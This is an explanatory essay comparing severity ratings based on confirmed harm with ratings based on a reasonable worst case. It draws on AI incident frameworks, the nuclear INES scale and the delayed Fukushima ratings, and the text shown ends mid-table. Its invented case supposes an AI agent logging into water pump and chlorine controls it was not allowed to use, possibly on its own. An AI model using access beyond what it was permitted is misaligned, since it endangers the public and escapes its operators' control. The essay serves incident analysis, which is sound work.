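# Rating the severity of an incident on confirmed evidence or on a reasonable worst case

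## What can a severity level be based on?

A severity level is a step on an ordered scale of how bad an event is. Nuclear regulators use such levels to describe accidents, governments use them to plan for floods and pandemics, and researchers have begun to assign them to incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). Once an event is over and investigators have worked out what it did, choosing a level is mostly a matter of applying the scale correctly. While the event is still unfolding, the rater also has to decide whether to base the level on the harm that investigators have established so far or on the worst outcome that is still plausible.

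Confirmed evidence and a reasonable worst case can differ widely, as in this invented incident. A company sells an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to 140 water utilities in one country. The utilities use it to schedule repairs. On a Monday, an engineer notices that the agent's account has logged in to the system that controls pumps and chlorine dosing, which the agent is not supposed to use. By Wednesday, engineers have read the logs of 20 utilities and found such logins at 11. At one of the 11, a setting changed, a pumping station stopped for four hours, and 300 households lost water pressure. No doctor has reported an illness. Nobody knows whether the agent made the logins itself or an intruder used its password.

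Two raters, Dana and Piet, must rate the incident by Wednesday evening. On their scale of 1 to 5, a 2 is a short local disruption without injuries, and a 5 is many deaths or the loss of an essential service across much of the country. Dana chooses 2 because 300 households lost water pressure for four hours, which is a short local disruption, and nothing worse has been found. Piet chooses 5 because whoever controls the account may be able to change the chlorine dosing at 140 utilities, and nobody has yet looked for damage at most of them.

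Dana doesn't dispute any of this. The two agree on the known facts, the open questions and the odds of a mass poisoning. But Dana rates how much harm anyone has established, while Piet rates how much harm the event could plausibly turn out to involve, including future damage and any damage that has already happened at a utility whose logs nobody has read.

Real events produce the same split. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, assessed ten AI incidents against criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The team rated the realised severity at 2–3 and the potential severity, if someone had exploited the hole, at 4–5. The range was wider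 for the Fukushima nuclear accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rates nuclear events on a seven-level scale, and a table in its manual, *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), sets out what the authorities knew in the first days of the accident. Those facts allowed any level from 3 to 7.

Dana and Piet cannot resolve their disagreement by choosing 3 or 4, because those levels would describe an outcome that neither of them has in mind. Their ratings may also be further apart than they look. Each step up on INES stands for an event about ten times as severe, according to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* page. If the invented scale worked the same way, Piet's level would stand for about a thousand times the harm of Dana's. How high a worst case can be rated also depends on how the scale defines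 its top level. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed experts using a five-level scale whose level 5 requires, for physical harm, more than a million deaths or an existential threat to humanity. Piet's scenario would probably fall short of that.

### Severity, likelihood and confidence

Severity is the size of a harm. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, defines it as "the magnitude or intensity of negative impacts" resulting from an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unintended consequences. Severity is a property of an outcome, so the poisoning of a town would be equally severe whether its probability was one in two or one in a million.

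Likelihood is the chance that an outcome occurs, or that it has already occurred unnoticed. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. A likelihood means little until the rater names the outcome it refers to. On the UK government's *Risk assessments* page, which accompanies an earlier edition of its public list of national risks, the percentage is the chance that the worst plausible version of the risk occurs at least once in the period. A milder flood or outage would normally be more likely.

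Confidence is the strength of the evidence behind a judgement. Dana and Piet might both put the odds of a mass poisoning at one in twenty and admit that this is little better than a guess, with 120 sets of logs unread. A specialist who had studied a hundred similar intrusions might give the same odds with much higher confidence. Under the World Health Organization (WHO) *User manual for the Member State Rapid Risk Assessment (MS-RRA) tool*, assessors on national health teams rate likelihood and impact, write down what they do not know, and separately assign a level of confidence.

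A rater who combines all this into one number loses information. If Piet lowered his 5 to a 3 because a poisoning is improbable, readers couldn't distinguish his rating from a 3 given to a moderate harm that had certainly occurred.

Some severity scales have step names that mix severity with whether harm has occurred. Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event that leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. They count a near miss, an event that almost caused harm, as a hazard. They treat severity and "materialisation", meaning whether a harm is potential or actual, as separate dimensions, so a hazard can be serious. Yet one of the severity scales they collected from more than 30 frameworks and laws runs from hazard through incident, serious incident and accident to catastrophe. On that scale, an event that has caused no harm stays at the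 lowest step, however severe the harm it could lead to. The field has not agreed on whether near misses count as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition, and reports that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025.

### What has to be confirmed

Confirmed evidence can mean evidence that the event happened, that harm followed, or that the suspected system caused the harm, so a rater who relies on it has to say which of these need confirming. Evidence for one can arrive long before evidence for another, often from different people.

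In the water case, the logs show that the event happened at 11 utilities but not whether it happened at 120 others. Even this basis, the simplest of the three, depends on someone noticing the event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

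An event can be confirmed while its harm stays unconfirmed, because the harm happens somewhere else. Gomez and colleagues describe developers who can see their model give someone help with a weapon, or can see that someone has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but cannot see what follows. The people who could recognise the harm cannot see the event. In the water case, the company holds the login records, while a doctor who saw a patient with chemical burns in the throat would have no reason to suspect a software agent.

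Cause is usually the hardest of the three. In the framework that Gomez and colleagues tested, raters judge whether AI was a causal factor, and how confident they are, before they rate severity. One of the ten test cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the Indian authorities disrupted. The involvement of AI was unconfirmed, the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology, and the case ended as a "discard", meaning it needed no international response. That outcome doesn't measure how bad a ricin attack would be. For some harms, AI's causal role may never be confirmed. The team found that with psychological harm from long use of chatbots, nobody can say for a single interaction whether the harm would have occurred without the AI.

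Doubt about the cause doesn't change the severity of an established harm, since the 300 households lost their water whoever logged in. But it can change the worst case, because if the agent acted on its own, every copy of it might do the same, whereas an intruder may hold only some of the passwords. The cause also determines whether the event belongs on a scale for AI incidents. Dana requires proof of the event and the harm, and rates the incident 2. A stricter colleague who also required proof of the cause would give it no AI severity level on Wednesday, even though both have the same facts and rely on confirmed evidence.

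Sidhu and colleagues describe one way to record such doubts. The AI Incident Database hosts a scheme for classifying the technical causes of failures, in which each label is marked "known" or "potential" to show how confidently the person classifying the incident could assign it.

### Ratings and the two ways they go wrong

Dana's 2 is a confirmed-evidence rating, based only on what investigators have established has happened so far. Piet's 5 is a worst-case rating, based on the reasonable worst case of the event. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a reasonable worst-case scenario as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. UK planners apply this idea to risks that may occur in the coming years, while a worst-case rating applies it to an event that has already begun.

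Both levels are also provisional, because Dana and Piet issue them on incomplete information and expect to revise them. Calling a level provisional doesn't specify what it is based on. It could also be based on a forecast, as the IAEA advises that a provisional INES rating should express the best possible judgement of the final outcome. With the odds of a poisoning at one in twenty, a rater who followed that advice on Wednesday would probably choose a level close to Dana's, but would be forecasting the outcome rather than reporting a finding.

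Ratings based on confirmed evidence can be too low, and ratings based on a reasonable worst case can be too high. Two possible endings of the water case show how to measure each error. In one, engineers discover on the tenth day that a utility sent out over-chlorinated water on the second day and that dozens of its customers went to hospital, which makes the event a 4. Dana raises her level that day, eight days after the event reached that severity. This delay is called lag. Piet's rating has been 5 since the third day, one step too high. In the other ending, the remaining logs are clean, the utilities change the password, and the event closes as a 2. Dana's rating was right from the start, and Piet's was three steps too high. The amount by which ratings exceed the severity that events turn out to have is called inflation.

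Piet's levels can prove too high even if he misjudges nothing. If the odds of an outcome that deserves a 5 really are one in twenty, and he rates twenty such events by their worst case, then on average nineteen of his levels will be too high. A single inflated level is therefore weak evidence against the rater, and a fair test needs many cases. As long as the established facts hold up, Dana can only err by rating too low, because her level counts only the harm confirmed so far.

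### Four uses of a level

The harm from a wrong severity level depends on how people use it. The same level, whether 2 or 5, might go on Wednesday evening to a press officer, a head of operations, a lawyer and an archivist, who might each use it differently.

The press officer uses the severity level to inform the public, which is the purpose of INES. The IAEA warns that raising a low provisional rating or lowering a high one damages trust, and that frequent changes give the impression that nobody understands the situation. It suggests that an early statement setting a ceiling, such as that the event is no higher than Level 2, can prevent rumours. Nobody in the water case could honestly make that statement on the third day, when the press officer could say only that the event was at least Level 2.

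The head of operations uses the level to trigger a response. If the level is too low, the agent's account stays open for another night, and people's health may suffer. If it is too high, 140 utilities disconnect a tool they rely on and call in staff to run the pumps by hand. Health teams similarly use the WHO's *User manual for the Quick and Immediate Risk Assessment (QIRA) algorithm* to arrive at a risk level that comes with predefined immediate actions. The IAEA tells its members not to use INES for such decisions, because emergency measures have to come before the harm, whereas INES rates events after they happen. Some systems avoid the problem for a few kinds of event with pre-harm triggers, which are listed kinds of event that people must escalate even if no one has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues model theirs on the WHO's health regulations, which require states to report even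 a single case of smallpox.

A lawyer needs to know whether the company has to report the incident to an authority, and by when. Laws mostly use named categories of harm instead of numbers, but the effect is similar, because an incident that falls into a category has to be reported by a deadline. The European Union's AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, allows 2 days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days in other serious cases. A company that rates an incident too low misses its deadline and leaves the regulator uninformed. One that rates it too high files an unnecessary report, which may affect its liability, and if many companies do so, important reports become harder to find. The person choosing the level may also have a stake in it. The IAEA cautions that when a plant operator and its regulator negotiate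 a rating, the operator may feel pressure to go too low and the regulator to go too high.

The archivist can wait before settling on a rating, because others will use the record later to count and compare incidents. The IAEA lists reaching a final rating within six months as good practice. Ratings that nobody revises distort the statistics, either by including worst-case harm that never occurred or by omitting harm that was confirmed only after the first few days. A record can also hold more than one rating. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data on 1,498 incidents from a collection at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For each type of harm, the data include three severity ratings, one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one that the raters inferred from the information about the incident, with a separate column for confidence.

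## How does the nuclear event scale assign a level?

Several accidents at nuclear facilities drew international press attention in the 1980s, but countries had no common way of telling the public how serious such events were. In 1990 experts from the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency designed INES for this purpose, modelling it on the scales that compare earthquakes. National authorities apply it using the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), which they usually cite as the 2008 edition. Events without safety significance are Level 0, Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents.

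INES would satisfy neither Dana nor Piet, because its raters count some harm that has not happened, but only up to Level 3, and they rate the largest accidents without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

### Three areas and one result

A rater assesses each event in three areas. "People and the environment" covers radiation doses and radioactive material that has escaped. "Radiological barriers and controls" covers damage and contamination inside large facilities, such as a reactor core that melts but stays sealed in its containment building. "Defence in depth" covers safety provisions that failed without any of these consequences. The term means using several provisions, so that if one fails another still prevents an accident. The rater assigns a level in each area, and the highest is the event's rating.

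One of the manual's worked examples closely resembles the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. More than 10% of the reactor's fuel melted, but the containment held. Nobody outside the site could have received more than 0.8 millisieverts of radiation, less than a tenth of the dose to one member of the public that would make an event Level 2. The accident is rated Level 5 because of the melted core, although doses alone would leave it at Level 0.

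The IAEA wanted to keep small events well apart from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which is at Level 7, so it put Three Mile Island at Level 5 and a single death from radiation at Level 4. Each level is meant to be ten times as severe as the one below, but nobody can check this across the three areas because they have no common unit. For example, an abandoned radiotherapy source killed four people in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987. That accident is also at Level 5, the same as Three Mile Island, where a reactor core melted but no one was injured.

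### Measuring what escaped

For Levels 4 to 7, the main criterion in the area of people and the environment is the amount of radioactive material that reached the atmosphere, measured in terabecquerels (TBq). One terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. The IAEA words the definitions loosely because early estimates of a release can only be approximate, but it suggests boundaries at about 500, 5,000 and 50,000 TBq so that countries rate events consistently.

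| Level | Name | Release, as iodine-131 | Suggested range | Protective action the IAEA expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to hundreds of TBq | Up to about 500 TBq | Probably none beyond local food controls |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Hundreds to thousands of TBq | 500 to 5,000 TBq | Probably some, such as local sheltering or evacuation |
| 6 | Serious accident | Thousands to tens of thousands of TBq | 5,000 to 50,000 TBq | Very likely sheltering and evacuation |
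| 7 | Major accident | More than several tens of thousands of TBq | Above 50,000 TBq | Very likely sheltering and evacuation, with long-term effects on the environment |

A damaged reactor releases a mixture of isotopes, some far more dangerous than others, so raters convert the mixture into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. They multiply the activity of each isotope by a factor and add up the results. The factor is 40 for caesium-137, 20 for strontium-90, 10,000 for plutonium-239, 0.02 for tritium and zero for noble gases. The IAEA calls the choice of iodine-131 somewhat arbitrary. The scale began with power plants, where iodine-131 is generally one of the more significant isotopes in a release.

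Each factor is a ratio of two estimated doses. For a given concentration of an isotope in the air, the IAEA adds the dose that an adult would receive by breathing it to the dose that the adult would receive over 50 years from the part that settles on the ground:

dose = (breathing rate × dose per unit inhaled) + (speed of settling × 50-year dose per unit on the ground)

The factor is this dose divided by the corresponding dose for iodine-131. In units of 10⁻¹² sieverts, caesium-137 gives 12.9 from breathing and 195 from the ground, a total of 208. Iodine-131 gives 2.44 and 2.70, a total of 5.14. The factor for caesium-137 is therefore 208 divided by 5.14, or about 40.

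About 94% of the weighting factor for caesium comes from the radiation people would receive from contaminated ground over 50 years. A level issued in the first week of an accident therefore already includes an estimate of doses received decades later. The IAEA leaves out doses from eating contaminated food because it assumes food controls will prevent them, but it makes no similar allowance for people moving away. For contamination inside a facility, where the IAEA counts only doses from breathing in the material, the factor for caesium-137 is 0.6.

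The manual's Example 5 shows the whole procedure. It is a lightly altered account of a real event, apparently the 1957 fire at Windscale in the United Kingdom, which the IAEA lists at Level 5. Operators of an air-cooled reactor were heating its graphite to release energy that had built up there. Too much energy came out, and the uranium fuel and the graphite caught fire. The first sign of trouble came from air samplers about 800 metres away, which recorded ten times the normal radioactivity. The estimated release was 500 to 700 TBq of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 TBq of caesium-137. The rater works out a low and a high total:

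- low: 500 + (20 × 40) = 1,300 TBq
- high: 700 + (40 × 40) = 2,300 TBq

Both totals lie between 500 and 5,000 TBq, so the event is rated Level 5. In both, caesium accounts for a few per cent of the radioactivity released but more than 60% of the total after conversion. Counting only the iodine would have given 500 to 700 TBq, just above the boundary with Level 4.

The high total is nearly twice the low one, but both give Level 5. The release would have had to be more than double the high estimate to reach Level 6, or less than half the low one to fall to Level 4. Such wide levels help early on, when staff may know the order of magnitude of a release but not the exact amount.

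Level 7, the top level, has no upper boundary. In an example that matches Chernobyl, the release consists of 1.8 million TBq of iodine-131, 85,000 TBq of caesium isotopes and 10,000 TBq of strontium-90. Together these are equivalent to 5.4 million TBq of iodine-131, more than a hundred times the Level 7 threshold. An accident with a hundredth of that release could therefore also be rated Level 7. If the scale continued upwards in tenfold steps, the larger accident would be at Level 9.

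### Why the release counts and not the dose

Radiation doses are the simplest measure of what an event did to people, and raters use them for smaller events. For large accidents, the IAEA prefers the amount of radioactive material released, because doses depend heavily on how the authorities respond. If they evacuate a town in time, its residents receive little radiation even after a serious accident. A level based on doses would make that accident look minor and would not account for any land it contaminated.

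In another worked example, a reactor overheats and about half of its fuel pins fail. The police evacuate everyone within 2 kilometres, and nobody receives more than 1 millisievert. Experts estimate a release of 20 TBq, of which 2 TBq is iodine-131, 1 TBq is caesium-137 and the rest is noble gases. This is equivalent to 2 + (1 × 40) = 42 TBq of iodine-131, which is enough for Level 4, although the doses alone would put the event at Level 0.

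In the water case, a rater could require confirmation of the event, the harm or its cause. For a large nuclear release, INES requires evidence of the release and an estimate of its size, but not confirmed harm. An equivalent rule for the water case would rate the incident by how much over-chlorinated water left the treatment works, even if a warning had stopped everyone from drinking it.

Rating a release by its size avoids waiting for illnesses, which can take years to appear. It also means that a release can get a high level even if it causes little harm. A release that drifts over an empty sea gets the same level as an equal release over a city.

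### Damage that stays inside the plant

A core melt may release almost nothing if the containment building holds. Under the criteria for releases, doses and failed safety provisions alone, such an accident could reach no more than Level 3, the same as a near accident. The IAEA considered that too low, because the main protection has failed and only the containment still protects the public, so it wrote separate criteria for damage inside large facilities. An event is rated Level 4 if more than about 0.1% of the radioactive material in a power reactor's core escapes from the fuel, and Level 5 if more than a few per cent of the fuel melts. The 1980 accident at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux in France, in which one channel of fuel melted with no release outside the site, is rated Level 4.

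The IAEA counts a melted core among the "actual consequences" of an event, but gives it a high level mainly because of what the damage could have led to. This is explicit in the wording for facilities other than reactors, where a major release within the facility counts as Level 5 only if it brings a high probability of significant overexposure. The IAEA uses "high" here to mean similar to the probability of a release from the containment after a reactor accident.

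Staff cannot easily measure how much fuel has melted. The IAEA asks operators and regulators to agree in advance, plant by plant, on symptoms that can stand in for an inspection, such as the radioactivity of the cooling water or radiation readings inside the containment. This allows an earlier rating, but symptoms can mislead. In one worked example, the cooling water suggested that a handful of a reactor's 3,400 fuel rods had failed, but an inspection later found about 200 failures. The underestimate did not change the rating under the barrier criteria, because the damage amounted to only about 0.06% of the core's radioactive material.

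### Potential harm, up to Level 3

Most events that INES covers are failures of equipment or procedures, and many harm nobody. If raters looked only at actual consequences, every harmless event would be at Level 0, whether the failure involved a single gauge or the last safeguard before a meltdown. The IAEA decided at the outset that the scale also had to cover potential consequences, which it does by assessing defence in depth.

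The rater first identifies the worst outcome the activity could lead to if every safety provision failed. If that outcome would be at Level 5 or above, the event can reach at most Level 3 under defence in depth. The limit is Level 2 if the outcome would be at Level 3 or 4, and Level 1 if it would be no higher than Level 2. The rater then works out how many provisions remained to prevent that outcome. Common causes behind several failures, poor procedures or a weak safety culture can raise the rating by one level, but never beyond the limit.

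For reactors, the IAEA gives the example of a plant with four diesel generators to power its cooling if the outside electricity supply fails. If the supply fails and all four generators start, the event is Level 0. It is also Level 0 if one generator fails a test while the others work and the supply is on. But if staff discover that all four had been out of order for a month while the reactor was running, the event would probably be Level 3, even if the supply never failed. The chance of losing the supply in that month was relatively high, and if it had failed, nothing would have prevented an accident.

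To judge that chance, raters sort the failures that could start an accident by frequency. An "expected" failure has a frequency of more than one in a hundred per year, and an "unlikely" one no more than one in ten thousand. So the defence-in-depth rating reflects the worst case, the likelihood of reaching it and the strength of the remaining safeguards. Raters read the level from tables and don't have to calculate the probability of the accident.

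The assigned level can be well below the worst case, as it was for a leak at a plutonium recycling plant. Over about 24 hours, 31 kilograms of hot plutonium nitrate dripped from a pipe and dried into solid deposits. If the plant had been handling a more concentrated solution, the deposits might have exceeded the critical mass, the amount at which a nuclear chain reaction can start. The worst possible outcome for workers was a fatal dose, which is Level 4, and no safeguard against a chain reaction remained. The event is rated Level 2, though Piet would have chosen Level 4.

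The IAEA justifies capping near misses at Level 3 by saying that they only raise the likelihood of an accident. If each level is ten times as severe as the one below, a Level 3 near miss that could have become a Level 7 accident is rated one ten-thousandth as severe as that accident. The cap keeps inflation small, but the scale still merges severity with likelihood, so the level alone doesn't distinguish a near accident from an injury. In 1989 a fire at the Vandellòs nuclear power station in Spain knocked out safety systems and caused a near accident. In 1999 a radiography source in Yanango, Peru, caused severe radiation burns. Both events are rated Level 3. The IAEA deals with this by asking communicators to describe the confirmed consequences alongside the level, and to state clearly when there were none.

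Potential harm also plays a small part in the dose criteria. Raters count doses that people received and doses that they could easily have received. The IAEA explains in a footnote that raters should consider doses people might reasonably have received without knowing it, such as the dose to a driver who carried a source that had lost its shielding. The footnote does not allow them to invent a scenario different from the one that occurred.

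### Rating an event that is still developing

Potential harm counts toward the initial rating of a lost radioactive source but is removed later. A lost or stolen source of the most dangerous category is rated Level 3 while it is missing. If searchers then locate it somewhere safe and inaccessible, such as under water, and confirm that it exposed nobody, the rating drops to Level 1. In one worked example, a cobalt-60 source disappeared from a closed hospital, and the event was rated Level 3. Searchers found it a day later on open land two kilometres away, without its shielding. Fifteen people had received significant doses, and one of them lost a finger. Those doses also warranted Level 3, so the rating did not change. The IAEA asks raters to review the level when a source is found, and to estimate doses on realistic assumptions instead of worst cases.

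A reactor accident can get much worse while it is being rated. The IAEA writes that when a large release has not happened but could if the event is not brought under control, the provisional level is likely to rest on "what has actually occurred so far". Potential harm still counts, because all the criteria apply, but it can justify a rating no higher than Level 3.

Suppose a reactor loses its cooling one evening. While the fuel is intact, the level can be no higher than 3, even if every engineer on site expects the core to melt by morning. It rises to 4 once more than about 0.1% of the core's radioactive material has escaped from the fuel, and to 5 once more than a few per cent of the fuel has melted. It reaches 6 on the release criterion once the equivalent of about 5,000 TBq of iodine-131 has left the plant. A rater who follows this approach raises the level several times, each time after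 the damage has occurred, whereas Piet would have chosen 6 or 7 on the first evening.

The wording leaves raters some freedom. "Likely" describes what the IAEA expects and does not forbid a forecast, and elsewhere the agency recommends that a provisional rating draw on the judgement of people who understand the event as well as on the available information. The advice mentioned earlier, that a provisional rating should express the best judgement of the final outcome, comes from the IAEA's 2014 guidance, which includes an annex on severe accidents that are still evolving, with lessons from Fukushima. Whenever a core melt is probable but has not begun, a rater who follows the 2014 advice would choose a different level from one who rates only what has occurred.

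The IAEA encourages countries to share events at Level 2 or above within 24 hours if possible, and to issue a provisional rating if they need longer to establish the consequences. In the United States, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rate events on INES, and plant operators are not required to. Under the NRC's internal directive, *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026), the responsible office usually has 48 hours to propose a level, and must give a provisional one if it needs more time. The 48 hours start when staff determine that they can share the report, not when the event occurs. If an event at Level 0 or 1 has attracted international interest, the agency's commissioners also have three business days to review the rating before it goes to the IAEA. An office can therefore meet every deadline and still publish a level days after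 the event.

### Precautions and malicious acts

Authorities use separate emergency classes, not INES, to decide whom to evacuate. The IAEA also forbids treating an evacuation as evidence of a high INES level, because authorities sometimes take precautions that the release turns out not to justify.

A hospital technician's dosimeter, the badge that records a worker's radiation exposure, showed an overdose. She had no symptoms and there was no obvious source, but the hospital assumed the worst and barred her from controlled areas. Investigators later checked her workplace and her colleagues' readings and concluded that she had never received the dose. The event is rated Level 1 because the hospital failed to monitor exposure records and follow up an unusual reading. The hospital was right to act on the worst case while the facts were unknown, but the rater correctly dropped that assumption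 once investigators had ruled it out.

INES is also limited to civil uses of radiation and to the radiation safety aspects of an event, so it does not rate a worker's death from a fall at a nuclear plant. The IAEA excludes the effects of medical procedures on patients, security-related events, and malicious acts that deliberately expose people to radiation. The theft of a radioactive source is still rated, because it is a loss of control over dangerous material, but if the thief used the source to poison people, the poisoning would not be rated, however many died.

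If a scale with the same exclusion covered the water case, whether the incident could have a level would depend on who made the logins, which is still an open question. The hospital example suggests that suspicion of malice alone does not remove an event from INES. A colleague might have tampered with the technician's dosimeter, but nobody found direct evidence, and the event kept its rating.

### Later revisions of the manual

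In the 2001 edition of the IAEA's *The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES)*, Level 4 was an "accident without significant off-site risk" and Level 5 an "accident with off-site risk". The 2008 edition replaced these names with accidents with "local" and "wider" consequences. The older name for Level 5 described Three Mile Island better, because the accident posed a risk to the surrounding area but had very small consequences there.

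In April 2018, more than 70 participants from 51 member states met to review a draft of a new manual. According to the IAEA (2018), the draft took account of experience from Fukushima, aligned the terminology with the agency's safety standards, updated the technical data behind the rating criteria and added a chapter on public communication. The agency's announcement mentioned no change to the Level 3 cap or the basis of provisional ratings.

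The new edition does not seem to have appeared. When the NRC reissued its directive in January 2026, it kept the 2008 edition as the handbook for its staff. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety agency, also still names the 2008 edition as the applicable manual in *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. If a reactor accident began today, raters would still use criteria that the IAEA wrote before Fukushima, along with the guidance it added in 2014.

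## How late did the Fukushima rating come?

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's east coast. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), lost the ability to cool three reactors. Over the next 32 days Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), issued four provisional INES ratings. It based each on what it knew had happened so far, as the INES manual leads a rater to do, so the dates can be used to measure how far such ratings lag in a severe accident.

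### Four ratings in 32 days

Naoto Sekimura, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, chaired the committee that was to advise on Japan's official INES level. He writes in *Overview of the Accident in Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants* (2011) that NISA issued its first ratings about ten hours after the earthquake, which would be shortly before 1 a.m. on 12 March. NISA put six reactors at Level 3 for lost defence in depth: units 1, 2 and 3 at Daiichi, and units 1, 2 and 4 at Fukushima Daini, a second TEPCO plant nearby.

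Some press accounts omit this step and start with Level 4, which NISA announced for Daiichi's unit 1 on the evening of 12 March. By then staff had vented gas from the unit's containment, an explosion had wrecked the reactor building, and monitors had detected radioactive iodine and caesium outside. NISA concluded that more than 0.1% of the radioactive material in the core had escaped, according to the summary of the government's accident report published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2011).

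On 18 March NISA raised units 1, 2 and 3 each to Level 5 because it judged that several per cent of the cores' radioactive material had escaped. Its report to the IAEA also mentioned radiation above 0.5 millisieverts per hour at the site boundary, according to Dalton (2011) in *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*, written for the nuclear news agency NucNet. Levels 4 and 5 both came from the criteria for damage inside a plant, which go no higher than 5. On 12 April NISA switched to the criteria for releases to the environment and rated the three reactors together as one Level 7 event, without ever having used Level 6.

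Working out the lag also requires the dates on which the accident reached each level, which come from later reconstructions. In a TEPCO simulation that Sekimura presented, fuel in unit 1 began to melt about five hours after the earthquake, and most of the core had fallen to the bottom of the reactor vessel by the next morning. The date for Level 7 comes from a newspaper report of 14 April, reposted on a blog as justarepeater's *more on level 7* (2011). In that report, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), a government advisory body, said most of the release occurred before about 15 March. Even half of the lowest official estimate of the release would be 185,000 TBq, more than three times the Level 7 boundary.

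| Level | NISA announced it | NISA's main evidence | The accident probably reached it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 March, about 00:45 | Emergency core cooling lost | 11 March, about 15:40 | 9 hours |
| 4 | 12 March, evening | More than 0.1% of unit 1's core material released | 11 March, evening | 1 day |
| 5 | 18 March | Several per cent of core material released | 12 March, morning | 6 days |
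| 7 | 12 April | Release of at least 370,000 TBq | About 15 March | 28 days |

If these reconstructions are right, NISA's first three ratings were too low when it announced them. The 18 March rating was two levels too low, a factor of about a hundred on a scale where each level is ten times as severe as the one below.

According to the newspaper report, the French Nuclear Safety Authority rated the accident Level 6 in mid-March, and the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, put it at 6 or 7. NISA's highest rating at the time was still 4. The foreign ratings had no official standing, because under INES each country rates the events on its own territory (IAEA, 2018).

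### The release estimates behind Level 7

NISA and the NSC published separate estimates on 12 April. NISA based its estimate on an analysis of the damaged reactors, while the NSC inferred its estimate from radioactivity measured in the air and a model of how it had spread. *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), the notice announcing the new rating from METI, the economy ministry to which NISA belonged, converted both estimates to iodine-131 equivalents with the INES factor for caesium-137. In June NISA published higher figures for both isotopes. The June figures in the last column use the same factor.

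| Estimate (TBq) | Iodine-131 | Caesium-137 | Total as iodine-131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISA, 12 April | 130,000 | 6,100 | 370,000 |
| NSC, 12 April | 150,000 | 12,000 | 630,000 |
| NISA, June | 160,000 | 15,000 | 760,000 |
| Chernobyl, for comparison | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 5,200,000 |

METI left strontium out of the Chernobyl total, which is why it falls slightly below the IAEA's 5.4 million.

The two April estimates agree closely on iodine but differ by a factor of two on caesium. NISA's June total is about double its April one. These differences are large, but none of them affects the level. The accident would drop to Level 6 only if the true release were less than a seventh of NISA's April estimate.

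### Where the four weeks went

Part of the delay came from broken instruments. Most of the radiation monitoring posts around the plant failed at the start, and the education ministry took over compiling measurements only on 16 March. The government's computer system for tracking the state of a damaged reactor received no data from the plant, and SPEEDI, its system for forecasting where radioactive material would spread, had no figure for the release, so neither could do its main job. NISA's spokesman, Hidehiko Nishiyama, said that rapid changes in pressure and temperature inside the reactors had made evaluation difficult.

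On 23 March, according to the newspaper report, the authorities published a SPEEDI calculation of the release over the first 12 days. The low end of its range was 30,000 TBq, which is Level 6, and the high end was well above the boundary for Level 7. NISA still kept the rating at 5 for another 20 days. If the newspaper described the calculation correctly, missing measurements explain at most eight of the 28 days of lag.

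Rating the reactors separately explains even less of the delay. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011) counted eight INES entries for the two plants before the change, and the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) records that the new rating replaced three separate Level 5s. If three reactors released 370,000 TBq between them, at least one released 123,000 TBq or more, which is Level 7 by itself. Adding releases together can push an accident over a boundary, but it wasn't necessary here. Separate ratings may still have slowed NISA down by keeping it on the criteria for damage inside each reactor, which go no higher than Level 5.

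NISA applied the provisional rule by rating on "What is known", in Sekimura's phrase. This kept the rating at 3 on the first night, before the worst damage, and ruled out Level 7 until a very large release had taken place. After 15 March the rule no longer prevented a Level 7 rating, and it doesn't require a precise figure for the release.

The remaining explanation is that NISA was reluctant to raise the rating. In mid-March it defended Level 4 by saying that the crisis would not harm people's health, although the release criteria do not depend on health effects. Until the day of the upgrade, Nishiyama maintained that it was "too early to raise it to Level 6". Seiji Shiroya, a member of the NSC, which estimated the release from monitoring data, told reporters that he had thought the accident might be a Level 7 but that the decision belonged to NISA. Hirotada Hirose, a disaster researcher,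 suspected that the government might have played the accident down to prevent panic, but the dates alone can't distinguish this from ordinary caution. In its June summary, the government conceded that NISA should have issued the last rating sooner.

### What the delay cost

The government evacuated people without waiting for a rating. The prime minister set the evacuation zones by judging whether a release was possible, which is close to Piet's reasoning, whereas the rating followed Dana's.

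| Time | Order or announcement | Highest INES level in force |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 21:23 | Evacuate within 3 km, stay indoors from 3 to 10 km | None |
| 12 March, 05:44 | Evacuate within 10 km | 3 |
| 12 March, 18:25 | Evacuate within 20 km | 3, raised to 4 that evening |
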